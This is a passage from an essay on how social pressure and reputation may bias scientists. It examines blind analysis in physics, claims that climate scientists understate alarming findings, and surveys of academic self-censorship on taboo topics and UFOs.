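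Another of Jeng's cases more closely resembles social pressure. In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property. Their model predicted a value of 1, and they found 1.02, with an error of 0.10. The true value is about 2. The American physicist Barnett had obtained 2.0 and 2.3 in his own experiments at around the same time. After hearing of Einstein's result, he repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4. He had abandoned a nearly correct answer, but we can't tell from the numbers whether he was afraid to contradict Einstein or assumed Einstein was more likely to be right.

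The same ambiguity affects a story about the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan's value was slightly wrong, and Schaefer repeats the physicist Richard Feynman's account of how later experimenters moved away from it only in small steps. Schaefer adds that nobody wanted to contradict a Nobel prize winner. But Henrion and Fischhoff trace Millikan's error to a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Anyone who relied on the same figure would have repeated the error, even if Millikan's prize had no influence on them.

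### Hiding the answer

In a blind analysis, researchers make all their corrections and decide which data to keep before they learn the result, so they can't steer towards a particular answer. One common method is to add a secret number to the data. Somebody outside Ana's laboratory might shift all her dates by the same amount, up to 300,000 years in either direction, and reveal it only when she had finished looking for mistakes. Until then, she couldn't tell whether a correction was moving her dates towards a million years or away from it.

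The best-known demonstration came from a search for free quarks, particles that carry a third or two-thirds of an electron's charge. William Fairbank's group measured the charges on small niobium spheres and obtained −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328, very close to the expected −1/3, 0 and +1/3. Other laboratories found no such fractional charges. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the physicist Luis Alvarez noticed that the group had to make several corrections and choose which runs to accept, and suggested a blind analysis. Jeng reports that the group then added an unknown number to the data, and the charges came out at +0.189 and +0.253, which fitted no major theory. The group published no more results on free quarks.

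This is good evidence that the group's choices had shaped its earlier results. But a free quark would have been a sensational discovery, so the bias had moved the group's results away from those of other laboratories. Blinding removes the influence of whatever answer a researcher hopes for, so a change in the result doesn't show whether she wanted to seem reasonable or to become famous.

Particle physicists had other reasons to adopt the method. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* mentions measurements from two accelerators that agreed with each other and with the accepted theory "far too well". It also describes particle properties whose published values changed a lot over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time. A field might correct a mistake in such small steps if nobody wanted to depart far from the previous result.

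At Fermilab in the United States, physicists measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, hid the result from themselves during the analysis. An outsider slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data, and six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own secret offset. They removed those offsets only after every group had finished, and corrected for the clock only after deciding to publish. The physicists could not have stopped when they reached the theoretical value, because they didn't know when they had reached it. Isaac reports a gap of 4.2 standard errors between measurement and theory, as both stood in 2021.

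Blinding has drawbacks. A blind analysis usually takes longer, and *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* argues that blinding can severely hamper the search for errors, since a strange result is often the first sign that something is wrong. Researchers may also miss an unexpected event in data they have agreed not to look at. They also need a rule for handling mistakes they notice after seeing the answer. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives an unwritten rule, which is to change nothing unless people would think it stupid not to.

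### Two values for the Hubble constant

Physicists do not always follow an accepted value. They argued for a long time about the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. For about twenty years, one group of astronomers reported values near 50 kilometres per second per megaparsec, and another reported values near 100. Croft and Dailey show that as late as the early 1990s, the two groups' results mostly differed by more than their stated errors allowed, both from each other and from the value of about 70 that later measurements supported. A new disagreement emerged in the 2010s, with estimates from the early universe's radiation at about 67 and many of those from stars and supernovae at about 73.

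Pressure to agree across the whole field was evidently too weak to settle either dispute. But Schaefer counts the older dispute as a case of bandwagons, because each camp kept reporting values sharply concentrated around its own favourite. Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations produced something similar when two close-knit groups with little contact settled on different methods. An astronomer may care much more about looking sound to her collaborators than to the rival camp.

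The distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud also affects estimates of the Hubble constant. According to Schaefer, changing that distance by 0.1 magnitudes would change the constant by 5%, or about 3.5 units, which is more than half the gap between 67 and 73. If astronomers had nudged the distance towards a wrong value, every estimate of the constant that relied on it would have been wrong in the same direction, even if the rest of the work was independent. At least up to 2010, estimates of the constant showed no sign of excessive agreement. Croft and Dailey found that the most recent of these differed from the reference value by about as much as their stated errors implied.

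## Do climate scientists understate alarming findings to look objective?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists lean mostly towards less alarming conclusions. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". By contrast, a physicist who wants her measurement to look right may nudge it up or down, depending on where the accepted value lies. Critics of climate science usually accuse it of exaggerating dangers to attract attention and funding.

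### The argument

Brysse and colleagues begin with the record of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that periodically reviews climate research. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In 2009 *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a review of hundreds of papers, found that heavy rainfall, ocean heat, sea level, the melting of ice sheets, the loss of Arctic sea ice and carbon dioxide emissions had all increased more than expected. Temperature had risen about as fast as projected, and the review listed nothing that scientists had exaggerated.

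Part of the argument is that outsiders punish scientists who sound alarming. In 1995 the IPCC definitely attributed global warming to human activity for the first time, and the fossil fuel industry attacked Ben Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told the researchers that the attack had made later authors more cautious.

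Scientists' own values also encourage them to understate alarming findings. Brysse and colleagues add to Merton's norms a list of personal qualities that scientists admire, such as restraint, moderation and freedom from emotion. A metre of sea-level rise is frightening however drily one describes it, so a scientist who predicts it may seem to have lost her detachment. She may therefore demand stronger evidence for it than she would for a dull result. Brysse and colleagues write that "what begins as an effort to preserve good judgment may in fact cloud it." Her colleagues' trust also matters a great deal to her career, and the wish to keep it can bias her work.

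A fear of predicting too much could explain a bias toward understatement, but ordinary caution could not. Someone who feared any error would also worry about predicting too little, and someone who stayed close to her colleagues' average would sometimes predict too much. Brysse and colleagues suspect that the fear of predicting too much has the most effect when a group has to agree on a joint assessment.

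### Scientific reticence

The NASA climate modeller James Hansen had made a similar complaint in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007). In a court case brought by car manufacturers, he had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The manufacturers' lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. He couldn't immediately think of any, although scientists he talked to in private had seemed deeply worried.

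Hansen suspected what he called the John Mercer effect, named after a glaciologist who warned in 1978 that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called his warning alarmist as more authoritative, although it wasn't obvious who was right. He also thought that cautious scientists found it easier to get grants. After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his research and publicly criticised the paper.

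Hansen's best evidence about private opinion comes from a scientific meeting in the late 1980s, held after he had told Congress that human-made warming was under way. Participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that the warming was "probably there". One said they were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". A scientist who thinks something is probably true may have a good reason not to assert it to a legislature, so this reluctance may not be preference falsification, even though it sounds like it.

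Hansen admitted that he couldn't see how to prove that reticence existed. His own forecast suggests a more innocent reason for his colleagues' silence. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about 5 metres by 2095. He said he could not prove the doubling rate. If the contribution doubled every twenty years instead, the total would be only about half a metre. A glaciologist could be deeply worried about the ice and still refuse to endorse a forecast that depended so heavily on a guess.

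Some of his peers did think less of him for speaking out. A news report on BioEd Online describes scientists dismayed by his impatience with "science's inherent caution". But he had been outspoken since the 1980s and still worked at NASA, so an eminent scientist could keep his career despite such disapproval.

### Crying wolf about ozone

In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of chlorine monoxide in the air above the Arctic, a sign that ozone might soon break down. They warned in a press release that an ozone hole like the one over Antarctica could develop that spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared.

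After NASA warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic, Brysse and colleagues report, the *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf out of "ideological environmentalism". A scientist at another government agency implied that the warning was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said that the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Nineteen years later, after an unusually long cold spell, an ozone hole did open over the Arctic, comparable to the holes over the Antarctic in some years.

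The critics judged NASA by the outcome, although its scientists had said only that a hole could form, and their chemistry was sound. The episode is good evidence that a failed warning can damage a scientific body's reputation and make it more guarded with the press, but weaker evidence about what scientists write in their papers. It also doesn't show how newspapers would have treated NASA if it had kept quiet and a hole had appeared.

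Brysse and colleagues say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Such criticism has since become common. In 2019 the *New York Times* published Eugene Linden's essay "How Scientists Got Climate Change So Wrong", in which he accused scientists of underestimating the danger for decades. Spratt (2025) raised the question again in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* Climate scientists can now expect public criticism for erring in either direction, though perhaps not equally harsh.

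In a 2009 interview reported in the paper, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that assessments follow a "crying wolf principle", because people stop believing someone who raises the alarm too often. He said that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than the published ones. Harris agreed that the IPCC had underemphasised extreme possibilities in each of its reports. If they are right, the published figures understated what scientists believed, and those beliefs were more accurate. But both men were describing scientists in general, and Brysse and colleagues don't compare anyone's private estimate with the figure that person published.

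### Leaving out the ice

The IPCC's 2007 report is a better-documented case. If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over several centuries or millennia. In the decade before the report, researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than their computer models had indicated, so the panel's authors knew the models were unreliable.

For its 2007 report, the IPCC calculated the contributions to sea-level rise that its scientists understood, such as the expansion of seawater as it warms, and assumed that the flow of ice into the sea would stay roughly constant. This gave a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The IPCC could have used ice-sheet models and warned readers about their flaws, published several rough estimates, or described its figure as a probable minimum. Within a few years, individual scientists were publishing estimates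 of up to two metres.

The IPCC disclosed that its models did not include the full effects of changes in ice flow, because published research provided no basis for including them, according to a passage of its report quoted on the climate blog RealClimate (2007). Many news stories still reported that the IPCC had reduced its forecast. The same passage shows that there was little real reduction, since the midpoints were within 10% of those from 2001 and the ranges were narrower mainly because the panel had treated uncertainty differently.

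Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the lead authors, said that many people had wanted the panel to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in". He thought they didn't know enough to answer. Several authors told Brysse and colleagues that the decision was the best judgement possible at the time. The refusal to guess is equally consistent with caring about evidence and with wanting to appear to care about it.

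Brysse and colleagues reply that the panel chose an option that was inherently less alarming than the alternatives. Leaving out an unknown quantity biases the total downward if that quantity is much more likely to raise the total than to lower it. To tell whether the panel was avoiding alarm or applying a rule about evidence, we would need a process that was just as hard to model but would have made the forecast *less* alarming. If the panel would have left that out too, it was applying a rule about evidence, and the forecast was low only because the process that happened to be poorly understood would have raised it. The paper doesn't offer such a case.

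Scientists could also have made low forecasts out of ignorance, without any fear of sounding dramatic. According to the Antarctic Environments Portal, they put Antarctica's contribution to sea-level rise close to zero until the early 2000s, when new satellites revealed that the continent was steadily losing ice. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a recent paper which warns that models still can't adequately represent some processes, so projections may be too low.

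Besides the models, the authors had some evidence from earlier warm periods, when seas were much higher. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) gives the example of the last interglacial, which began about 129,000 years ago. The world was then 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before the industrial revolution, and the sea was probably several metres higher. Such evidence suggests how far the sea might eventually rise, but it is a poorer guide to how much it will rise by 2100.

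### The dinosaurs and the asteroid

Climate scientists face political attacks, so it is hard to tell whether their own values alone would make them cautious. Brysse and colleagues therefore examine the dispute over whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, in which no industry had a stake. Many geologists resisted the idea in the 1980s. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote in 1982 that colleagues would typically greet a catastrophic explanation with "polite reserve" and prefer one that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". Stephen Jay Gould, who accepted the impact theory early, blamed the resistance on a false notion that gradual explanations were by definition more scientific.

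Geologists came to prefer gradual explanations in the nineteenth century, when they began to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and the clergy. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that physicists and chemists don't have this history, but think all scientists share a wider distrust of dramatic explanations.

The case shows that scientists can resist a dramatic theory without political pressure, but an asteroid was an unfamiliar cause as well as a dramatic one. Anthony Hallam, a prominent opponent, wrote in an article about an earlier extinction, that of shellfish, that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes within our experience and that independent evidence for strange events in space was much harder to find. Both objections would apply to an unfamiliar cause of something undramatic. Someone who thinks asteroid impacts are rare should also ask for more evidence before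 blaming one, just as Ana should before giving up a date that she thinks is 99% certain. The extinction debate is therefore better evidence of a general bias towards existing theories than of a bias against alarming ones.

### Checking the forecasts

If scientists generally prefer the less dramatic answer, most of their projections should have turned out too low. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, four predicted too much warming, and three predicted too little.

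A projection can fail because its authors misunderstood the climate or because people emitted more or less than they expected. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicts 0.3°C of warming per decade from an extra 0.6 watts, and the world warms by 0.2°C because it gets only an extra 0.4 watts. The prediction was 50% too high, but the model had the right relationship between the two, half a degree per watt. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts, so both the model and the observations imply

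3.7 × 0.5 = 1.85°C

of warming from a doubling. By this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, two implied too much warming and one too little. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic bias in either direction.

Some of the best-known early projections were too high. Hansen's middle scenario from 1988 overestimated later warming by about 54%, largely because he expected too much methane and other gases. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted about 0.3°C of warming per decade, and its assumed forcing grew 55% faster than the real forcing. Brysse and colleagues mention that the 1990 report predicted too much warming and sea-level rise, but they rest their case on later reports. If scientists' values have discouraged drama since the nineteenth century, those values should have affected the 1990 report too. Political attacks might explain the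 difference between that report and later ones, since the attack on Santer came after 1990, but then outside pressure would matter more than the argument allows.

For temperature, the answer also depends on when the comparison is made. A 2007 study found that warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the range the IPCC had projected in 2001. Pielke (2013), writing after several years of slower warming, found that warming was about half what the IPCC had projected in 1990 and below its projections from 1995, 2001 and 2007. With data up to 2017, the projections again appeared to match observed warming well.

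The sea-level record also looks better over a longer period. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes how Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and others checked an IPCC projection from 1996. The IPCC projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. The panel underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so it must have overestimated the other contributions by roughly 1 centimetre. A critic could therefore find either timidity or exaggeration, depending on which contributions they examined.

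Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* found that the two agreed well over 96% of the ocean's area. The errors went both ways, and the projections tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from changes in the ocean's mass, for example when ice melts.

These results make the list in *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* less impressive. It contains six quantities that ran ahead of expectations. If each had been equally likely to run ahead or behind, all six would run ahead by chance one time in 64. But sea level depends on both ocean heat and melting ice, so those three are closely connected. Counting them as one leaves four quantities and raises the chance to 1 in 16. Carbon dioxide emissions, also on the list, depend more on economics and politics than on climate science. In 2009 emissions were following the highest scenarios then in use, but climate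 scientists have since judged their worst-case emissions scenario implausible.

The underestimates that remain mostly involve ice. In Scientific American's *Why Scientists Got the Fast Pace of Arctic Warming Wrong*, Naomi Oreskes points out that the Arctic has warmed nearly four times as fast as the whole planet since 1979, which few models predicted. She suggests that scientists who fear accusations of hype may be subconsciously making their models too conservative. She accepts that the mismatch could also come from wrong measurements, or from studies that covered different periods or drew the Arctic's boundary in different places. But the models got global temperature about right, and sceptics watch that figure most closely, so it would be odd if fear of sceptics had made the models too conservative about the Arctic but not about the global average.

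Climate scientists made similar points in *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, Science Feedback's review of Linden's essay. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, agreed that polar ice was melting faster than early forecasts had suggested, but attributed the low forecasts to how little anyone knew about the melting then. The glacial geologist Lauren Simkins wrote that current projections were not "intentionally underestimated". Her reply doesn't quite answer Brysse and colleagues, who describe the bias as unintended. Climate scientists are also not neutral judges of whether their own profession has been timid.

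### What IPCC authors privately expect

Forecasts that turn out too low can't show whether the scientists who made them privately expected worse. Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024) addressed this more directly in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, asking 211 IPCC authors what they expected and what they thought their peers expected. If climate scientists habitually play down their fears in front of one another, they should overestimate their peers' optimism.

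The median author expected warming to peak at 2.7°C this century and thought other authors expected the same. But authors slightly overestimated their peers' optimism about how soon the world would stop adding carbon dioxide to the air (the median estimate was 2075, and the median guess of peers' estimates was 2070) and how much carbon dioxide people would be removing by 2050. Wynes and colleagues call this "weak evidence" for the least-drama hypothesis.

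Their private forecasts weren't worse than the published science either, since modellers also projected 2.7°C by 2100 under existing policies. Their answers about warming and net zero are harder to interpret together, because in the IPCC's scenarios, reaching net zero emissions by 2075 goes with only about 2°C of warming. The respondents may believe that the climate will respond more strongly than the models project, which would fit Shanklin's claim. But Wynes and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that some respondents misunderstood the question or didn't know what the models imply.

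Only 23% of those invited completed the survey, and most of the questions concerned what governments will do. The survey would also miss a bias shared by the whole community, because people who had all persuaded themselves to hold moderate expectations would still describe one another's views correctly.

The central claim, that underestimates are less likely than overestimates to harm scientists' reputations, has not been tested directly. Brysse and colleagues infer it from scientific norms and from cases such as the ozone warning, and *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* repeats it. Researchers could test it by asking climate scientists to rate two imaginary colleagues whose forecasts missed by the same amount, one too high and one too low.

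### Pressure towards alarm

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the opposite pressure, to sound alarming. Scientists who want to reduce a danger need public support, he wrote, and therefore media coverage, so they have to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He recognized that this conflicts with the duty to tell the whole truth, and he hoped that scientists could be both effective and honest. Critics often leave this out and quote him as admitting to dishonesty. Schneider assumed that journalists reward drama, though scientific colleagues may not.

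An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that this pull has changed the research itself. Its main example is RCP8.5, the highest of four standard scenarios that modellers use to make their results comparable. In it, coal use per person grows sixfold by 2100, though global coal use will more likely level off or decline. Climate scientists nevertheless described the scenario as "business as usual", and thousands of papers a year use it to predict the effects of warming. Its popularity doesn't prove that anyone wanted to frighten people, since a high scenario is useful for studying extreme risks and gives modellers a strong signal, but calling it business as usual made unlikely outcomes look like the expected ones.

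The essay also criticises studies that estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular disaster. One found that climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely but only about one degree hotter. Both can be true. Suppose the temperature of each year's hottest spell follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. A spell 2.6 degrees above today's average would come about once in 215 years. In a climate one degree cooler, the same temperature would be 3.6 degrees above average and would come about once in 6,300 years, so the extra degree makes it 29 times as likely. A researcher who puts the 30-fold figure in a press release has chosen the more dramatic of two accurate descriptions.

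Alarming mistakes sometimes get through review too. The IPCC's 2007 assessment, which Brysse and colleagues criticise for its caution about ice sheets, also contained the claim that all the Himalayan glaciers could melt by 2035. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* traces the date to a clerical error for 2350 that passed from a magazine to a campaign group's brochure and then into the report. If every reviewer had been especially suspicious of dramatic claims, someone should have caught it. But the error was in the volume on climate impacts, and the least-drama argument mainly concerns the volume on physical science.

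*Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) argues that many models are "too hot" and that the IPCC has concentrated on "alarmistic" scenarios. It favours models in which doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the world by 1.5 to 3°C, because they best reproduce the warming between the 1980s and the 2010s. Under a moderate emissions scenario, these models give 1.7 to 3.1°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with 2.0 to 3.8°C for models in the IPCC's preferred range. Selecting models by comparing just two decades is risky, because natural variation can make any one decade unusually warm or cool.

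If scientists simply preferred the least dramatic answer, they should have welcomed those low figures. Instead, the IPCC considers it very likely that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause between 2 and 5°C of warming. Its traditional central estimate is about 3°C, so the range extends about 2°C above that estimate but only about 1°C below it.

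## Do scientists stay silent about what they believe?

Some climate scientists who would have said in a secret ballot that humans were warming the climate did not want to say so to Congress. Saying what one doesn't believe goes further than staying silent, and the economist Timur Kuran named it "preference falsification". According to Kuran, people weigh the approval they would get for expressing the accepted view against the satisfaction of saying what they think. Silence can mislead people as much as lying does if they take it for agreement.

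Suppose ten geologists all privately doubt the old date for Ana's volcano. Nine of them would say so only after enough colleagues had. The first needs one colleague to have spoken, the second needs two, and so on up to nine. If the tenth is willing to speak before anyone else, the first geologist joins in, then the second, until everyone has spoken. If the tenth isn't willing, all ten stay silent and the field looks unanimous in accepting the old date, even though everyone's private opinion is the same as in the first case.

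Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people privately disagree with a view but wrongly think that others hold it. In one study, most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. Such a false consensus should be easy to break, since one honest person can reveal it, but it is harder to break if people who privately agree with the dissenter join in attacking her.

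### Criticising the dissenter

Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, propose that people sometimes criticise dissenters to look sincere. Someone who has conformed against her own judgement may worry that others can tell, and the criticism makes her look like a true believer.

In the first experiment, students graded three non-alcoholic wines after seeing the grades of four other tasters, all simulated by a computer. Wines A and B came from the same bottle, and wine C was the same wine with vinegar added. The four tasters praised A and ranked B below even C. After each student graded the wines, a sixth taster, also simulated, gave A and B the same high grade. The students then graded one another's ability as tasters, some publicly and some anonymously.

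Of the 51 students, 27 conformed to the group by rating B below A. These students favoured the tasters who had agreed with the group when their grades for the other tasters were public, but favoured the dissenter when the grades were anonymous. Students who had not conformed favoured the dissenter either way.

Some of the 27 may have been sincere. Eleven students went against the group and preferred B to the identical A, so a similar number might have preferred A without any pressure. But sincere believers should have marked the dissenter down in private too. The small sample is a bigger worry, because the result depends on splitting 51 people into groups by what they had said and who would see their grades.

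A second experiment, with 76 students, had the same pattern. The students read a deliberately meaningless passage by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the experimenters attributed to an invented Harvard philosopher. Students who graded it privately gave it between a C and a D on average, while those who had just seen four people praise it gave it about a B minus. Students who had praised it then rated a lone critic below the other admirers when the ratings were public, but rated them all about equally when the ratings were private. The experimenters had described the critic as a first-year student with weak grades and no philosophy courses. This description may have lowered the critic's ratings, but it was the same in both conditions.

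Criticising others also seems to make people look sincere. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had publicly praised the same passage, and guessed how that person had rated it confidentially beforehand. The average guess was 7.7 out of 10 when the person had also given a critic of the passage a low score for competence, and 6.3 when the person had scored the critic and an admirer equally.

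The students were strangers to one another and had nothing to lose by criticising. They also went along with the group only when they had some doubt about the right answer. In a pilot version, the group praised wine with vinegar in it, and the students disagreed. The date of an ash layer is more open to doubt than the taste of vinegar, so a geologist with private misgivings about the old date might be among Ana's harsher critics at a conference. The geologist would have less reason to be harsh in an anonymous referee's report, although the editor would still know who wrote it.

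### When an opinion suggests bad values

People may punish an opinion because of what they think it reveals about the person who holds it. In *Acceptable Discourse*, Golman (2020) models this as a signalling game in which listeners use a person's stated opinion to guess her values. In one of his examples, a person might have opposed the 2003 American invasion of Iraq because she doubted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, or because she was hostile to America, and listeners couldn't tell which.

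In a simple version of the model, stating an opinion is worth

reputation + λ × confidence,

where reputation is the probability that listeners assign to her having good values, confidence is how sure she is of the opinion she states, and λ is how much she cares about honesty. Suppose λ is 0.7 and 80% of people are patriotic. Half of the patriots think there is a 90% chance that the weapons exist, and would privately support the war. The other half think there is a 10% chance, and privately oppose it. The unpatriotic 20% oppose it whatever they think about the weapons.

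If everyone supports the war in public, listeners may assume that only an unpatriotic person would oppose it. A supporter then has a reputation of 0.8 and an opponent has a reputation of 0. If instead everyone says what they think, all supporters are patriots, and so are two-thirds of the opponents (opponents are 60% of the population, and patriotic opponents are 40%). The table gives the value of each statement under the two norms.

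| | Support, when all support | Oppose, when all support | Support, when all are honest | Oppose, when all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot who believes in the weapons | 1.43 | 0.07 | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Patriot who doubts them | 0.87 | 0.63 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Unpatriotic person | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.37 |

Under the first norm, everyone does best by publicly supporting the war, even though 60% of the population privately opposes it. Under the second, everyone does best by being honest. Both norms are stable, so the same people with the same beliefs could all support the war in public or openly disagree about it.

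Golman also finds that, where people do speak openly, dissent becomes safer as good values become more common. If 95% of people in the example were patriotic, about 90% of the war's opponents would be too, so opposing it would do little harm to anyone's reputation. People are least tolerant of dissent when they suspect that many of their neighbours have bad values.

Silence can then change what people privately believe. Golman assumes that some people reason in ways that make them more comfortable. A person who publicly supports the war would rather believe in it. If everyone else supports it too, she persuades herself that nearly all of them are patriotic and have no need to pretend. She then takes their support as strong evidence that the weapons exist, although it is no evidence, because they would have said the same thing whatever they believed. If people are openly divided, supporters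 of the war can instead persuade themselves that its opponents are all unpatriotic, and so ignore the opponents' doubts about the weapons.

Golman does not test these predictions, but his model suggests looking for silence among scientists where a claim could reflect badly on their values. If a geologist gives a volcano a late date, her colleagues are more likely to question her competence than her values. A psychologist who makes a claim about race or about men and women can look prejudiced.

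### What psychology professors keep to themselves

In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) surveyed opinions on taboo conclusions without taking a position on whether they are true. They first interviewed 41 scholars and drew up a list of ten such conclusions, for example that evolution has made men and women psychologically different. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at 133 universities to take an anonymous survey, and 470 answered at least part of it.

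The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true or false. They also rated how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs if the topic came up in a professional setting, such as a conference. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten conclusions. For each one, at least one professor was certain it was true and another was certain it was false.

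For nine of the conclusions, professors who thought the claim was true were more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. The exception was the claim that universities discriminate against Black people, for which those who thought it was false were more reluctant, with a correlation of 0.56. Colleagues who heard only the opinions people said aloud would therefore get a biased sample. If a department of 100 were evenly split on a claim, and 30% of those who believed it spoke up compared with 60% of the rest, colleagues would hear 15 people for it and 30 against.

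Tenured and untenured professors were about equally reluctant, with average ratings of 40.0 and 40.6. Professors were much more worried about attacks on social media (64 out of 100) and ostracism (55) than about losing their jobs (18), which is the only one of these that tenure protects against.

The same professors said they had little wish to punish anyone. Clark and colleagues asked how strongly they would support various actions against a scholar who gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for gender or racial differences in success. Average support was 15 out of 100 for ostracism, 11 for shaming on social media and 6 for dismissal. They felt contempt for colleagues who petition journals to retract papers on moral grounds. This looks like pluralistic ignorance, but the professors' fears may still have been reasonable, because a small minority can do a lot of damage. If 5% of the professors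 invited to the survey were willing to join an attack, that would be 230 people.

Only about one in ten of the professors invited took part, and those with strong feelings about censorship may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The respondents did resemble the profession in age, gender, rank and politics. The survey may also have caused some of the reluctance it measured, since participants read that their peers considered these conclusions taboo. And a reluctant professor may speak anyway, or stay quiet without stating a view she doesn't hold. The survey is therefore better evidence of pressure than of preference falsification.

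FIRE's *Silence in the Classroom* (2024) draws on a much larger sample of 6,269 faculty members at 55 American colleges and universities. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, reports widespread worry and self-censorship, particularly among the political minority, though few respondents said they had faced explicit threats or discipline.

### Unidentified objects

Political values can't explain every case of academic silence. Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell surveyed professors about unidentified anomalous phenomena, the American government's term for what most people call UFOs. They emailed nearly 40,000 professors in 14 disciplines at 144 American research universities, asking how curious they were about the subject, how closely they had followed the news and whether they might research it. One recipient replied that tenure "might be tricky" for the researchers, according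 to the University of Virginia's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange* (2023).

A survey on unidentified aerial phenomena drew usable responses from 1,460 professors, about 4% of those emailed. The Register's *Nearly 1 in 5 academics admit close encounters of the anomalous kind* (2023) reports that 64% of them thought it very important or essential for academics to be involved in research on the subject. Curiosity was stronger than scepticism in every discipline, yet fewer than 1% had ever done such research, according to Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs*. That article attributes the gap partly to fear of ridicule and lost funding. *Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth of academic survey* (2023) adds that respondents were more willing to take part if reputable people in their field did.

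The headlines about sightings exaggerate one result, because the 19% who answered yes meant that they *or someone close to them* had seen something they couldn't identify. One respondent who reported two sightings had stopped telling people about them because people "thought I was crazy or lying".

People who care about UFOs were probably more likely to open the email, and many recipients apparently took it for spam, so we can't infer much about professors in general from the 64%. Few of the respondents would have had the means to study UFOs even if nobody laughed at them. But there is some evidence that studying UFOs can hurt an academic's career. In a follow-up survey in 2024, about 28% of respondents said they might vote against tenure for a colleague who did this research. If so, academics who are curious about the subject have a good reason to leave it alone, as Ana did in the version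 of her story where she moves to a different mountain.

### Harm, doubt or fear?

Scientists may keep quiet to protect other people rather than their own reputations. An earlier paper led by Clark, *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argues that scientists often suppress research because they think it would do harm. It cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. But these figures measure support for silencing others, and people may have different reasons for silencing themselves.

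In the survey of psychologists, professors who were more reluctant to share their views were somewhat more likely to say that truth should come before social goals (a correlation of 0.23) and to support complete academic freedom. This is rough evidence that they didn't keep quiet mainly for fear of doing harm, since that fear should have made them more willing to put social goals first. But on four of the ten conclusions, the more reluctant professors also had a stronger wish to discourage research, so concern about harm may explain some of their silence.

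Others may say nothing because they are unsure, and those who haven't studied the subject may reasonably leave it to colleagues who have. But if doubt were the only reason for silence, people who were certain a claim was true would be as willing to speak as people who were certain it was false. In Clark and colleagues' survey, reluctance to speak rose with belief in nine of the ten claims and with disbelief in the other, as one would expect if people were avoiding the less respectable answer. Some of the correlations were weaker, so other motives may also have mattered a good deal.

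### Betting on replications

Surveys on taboo subjects can't show whether private opinions are more accurate than public ones, because nobody knows the right answers. Replications offer a way to check. If researchers can predict which published findings will fail to replicate, they have doubts that the journals don't record.

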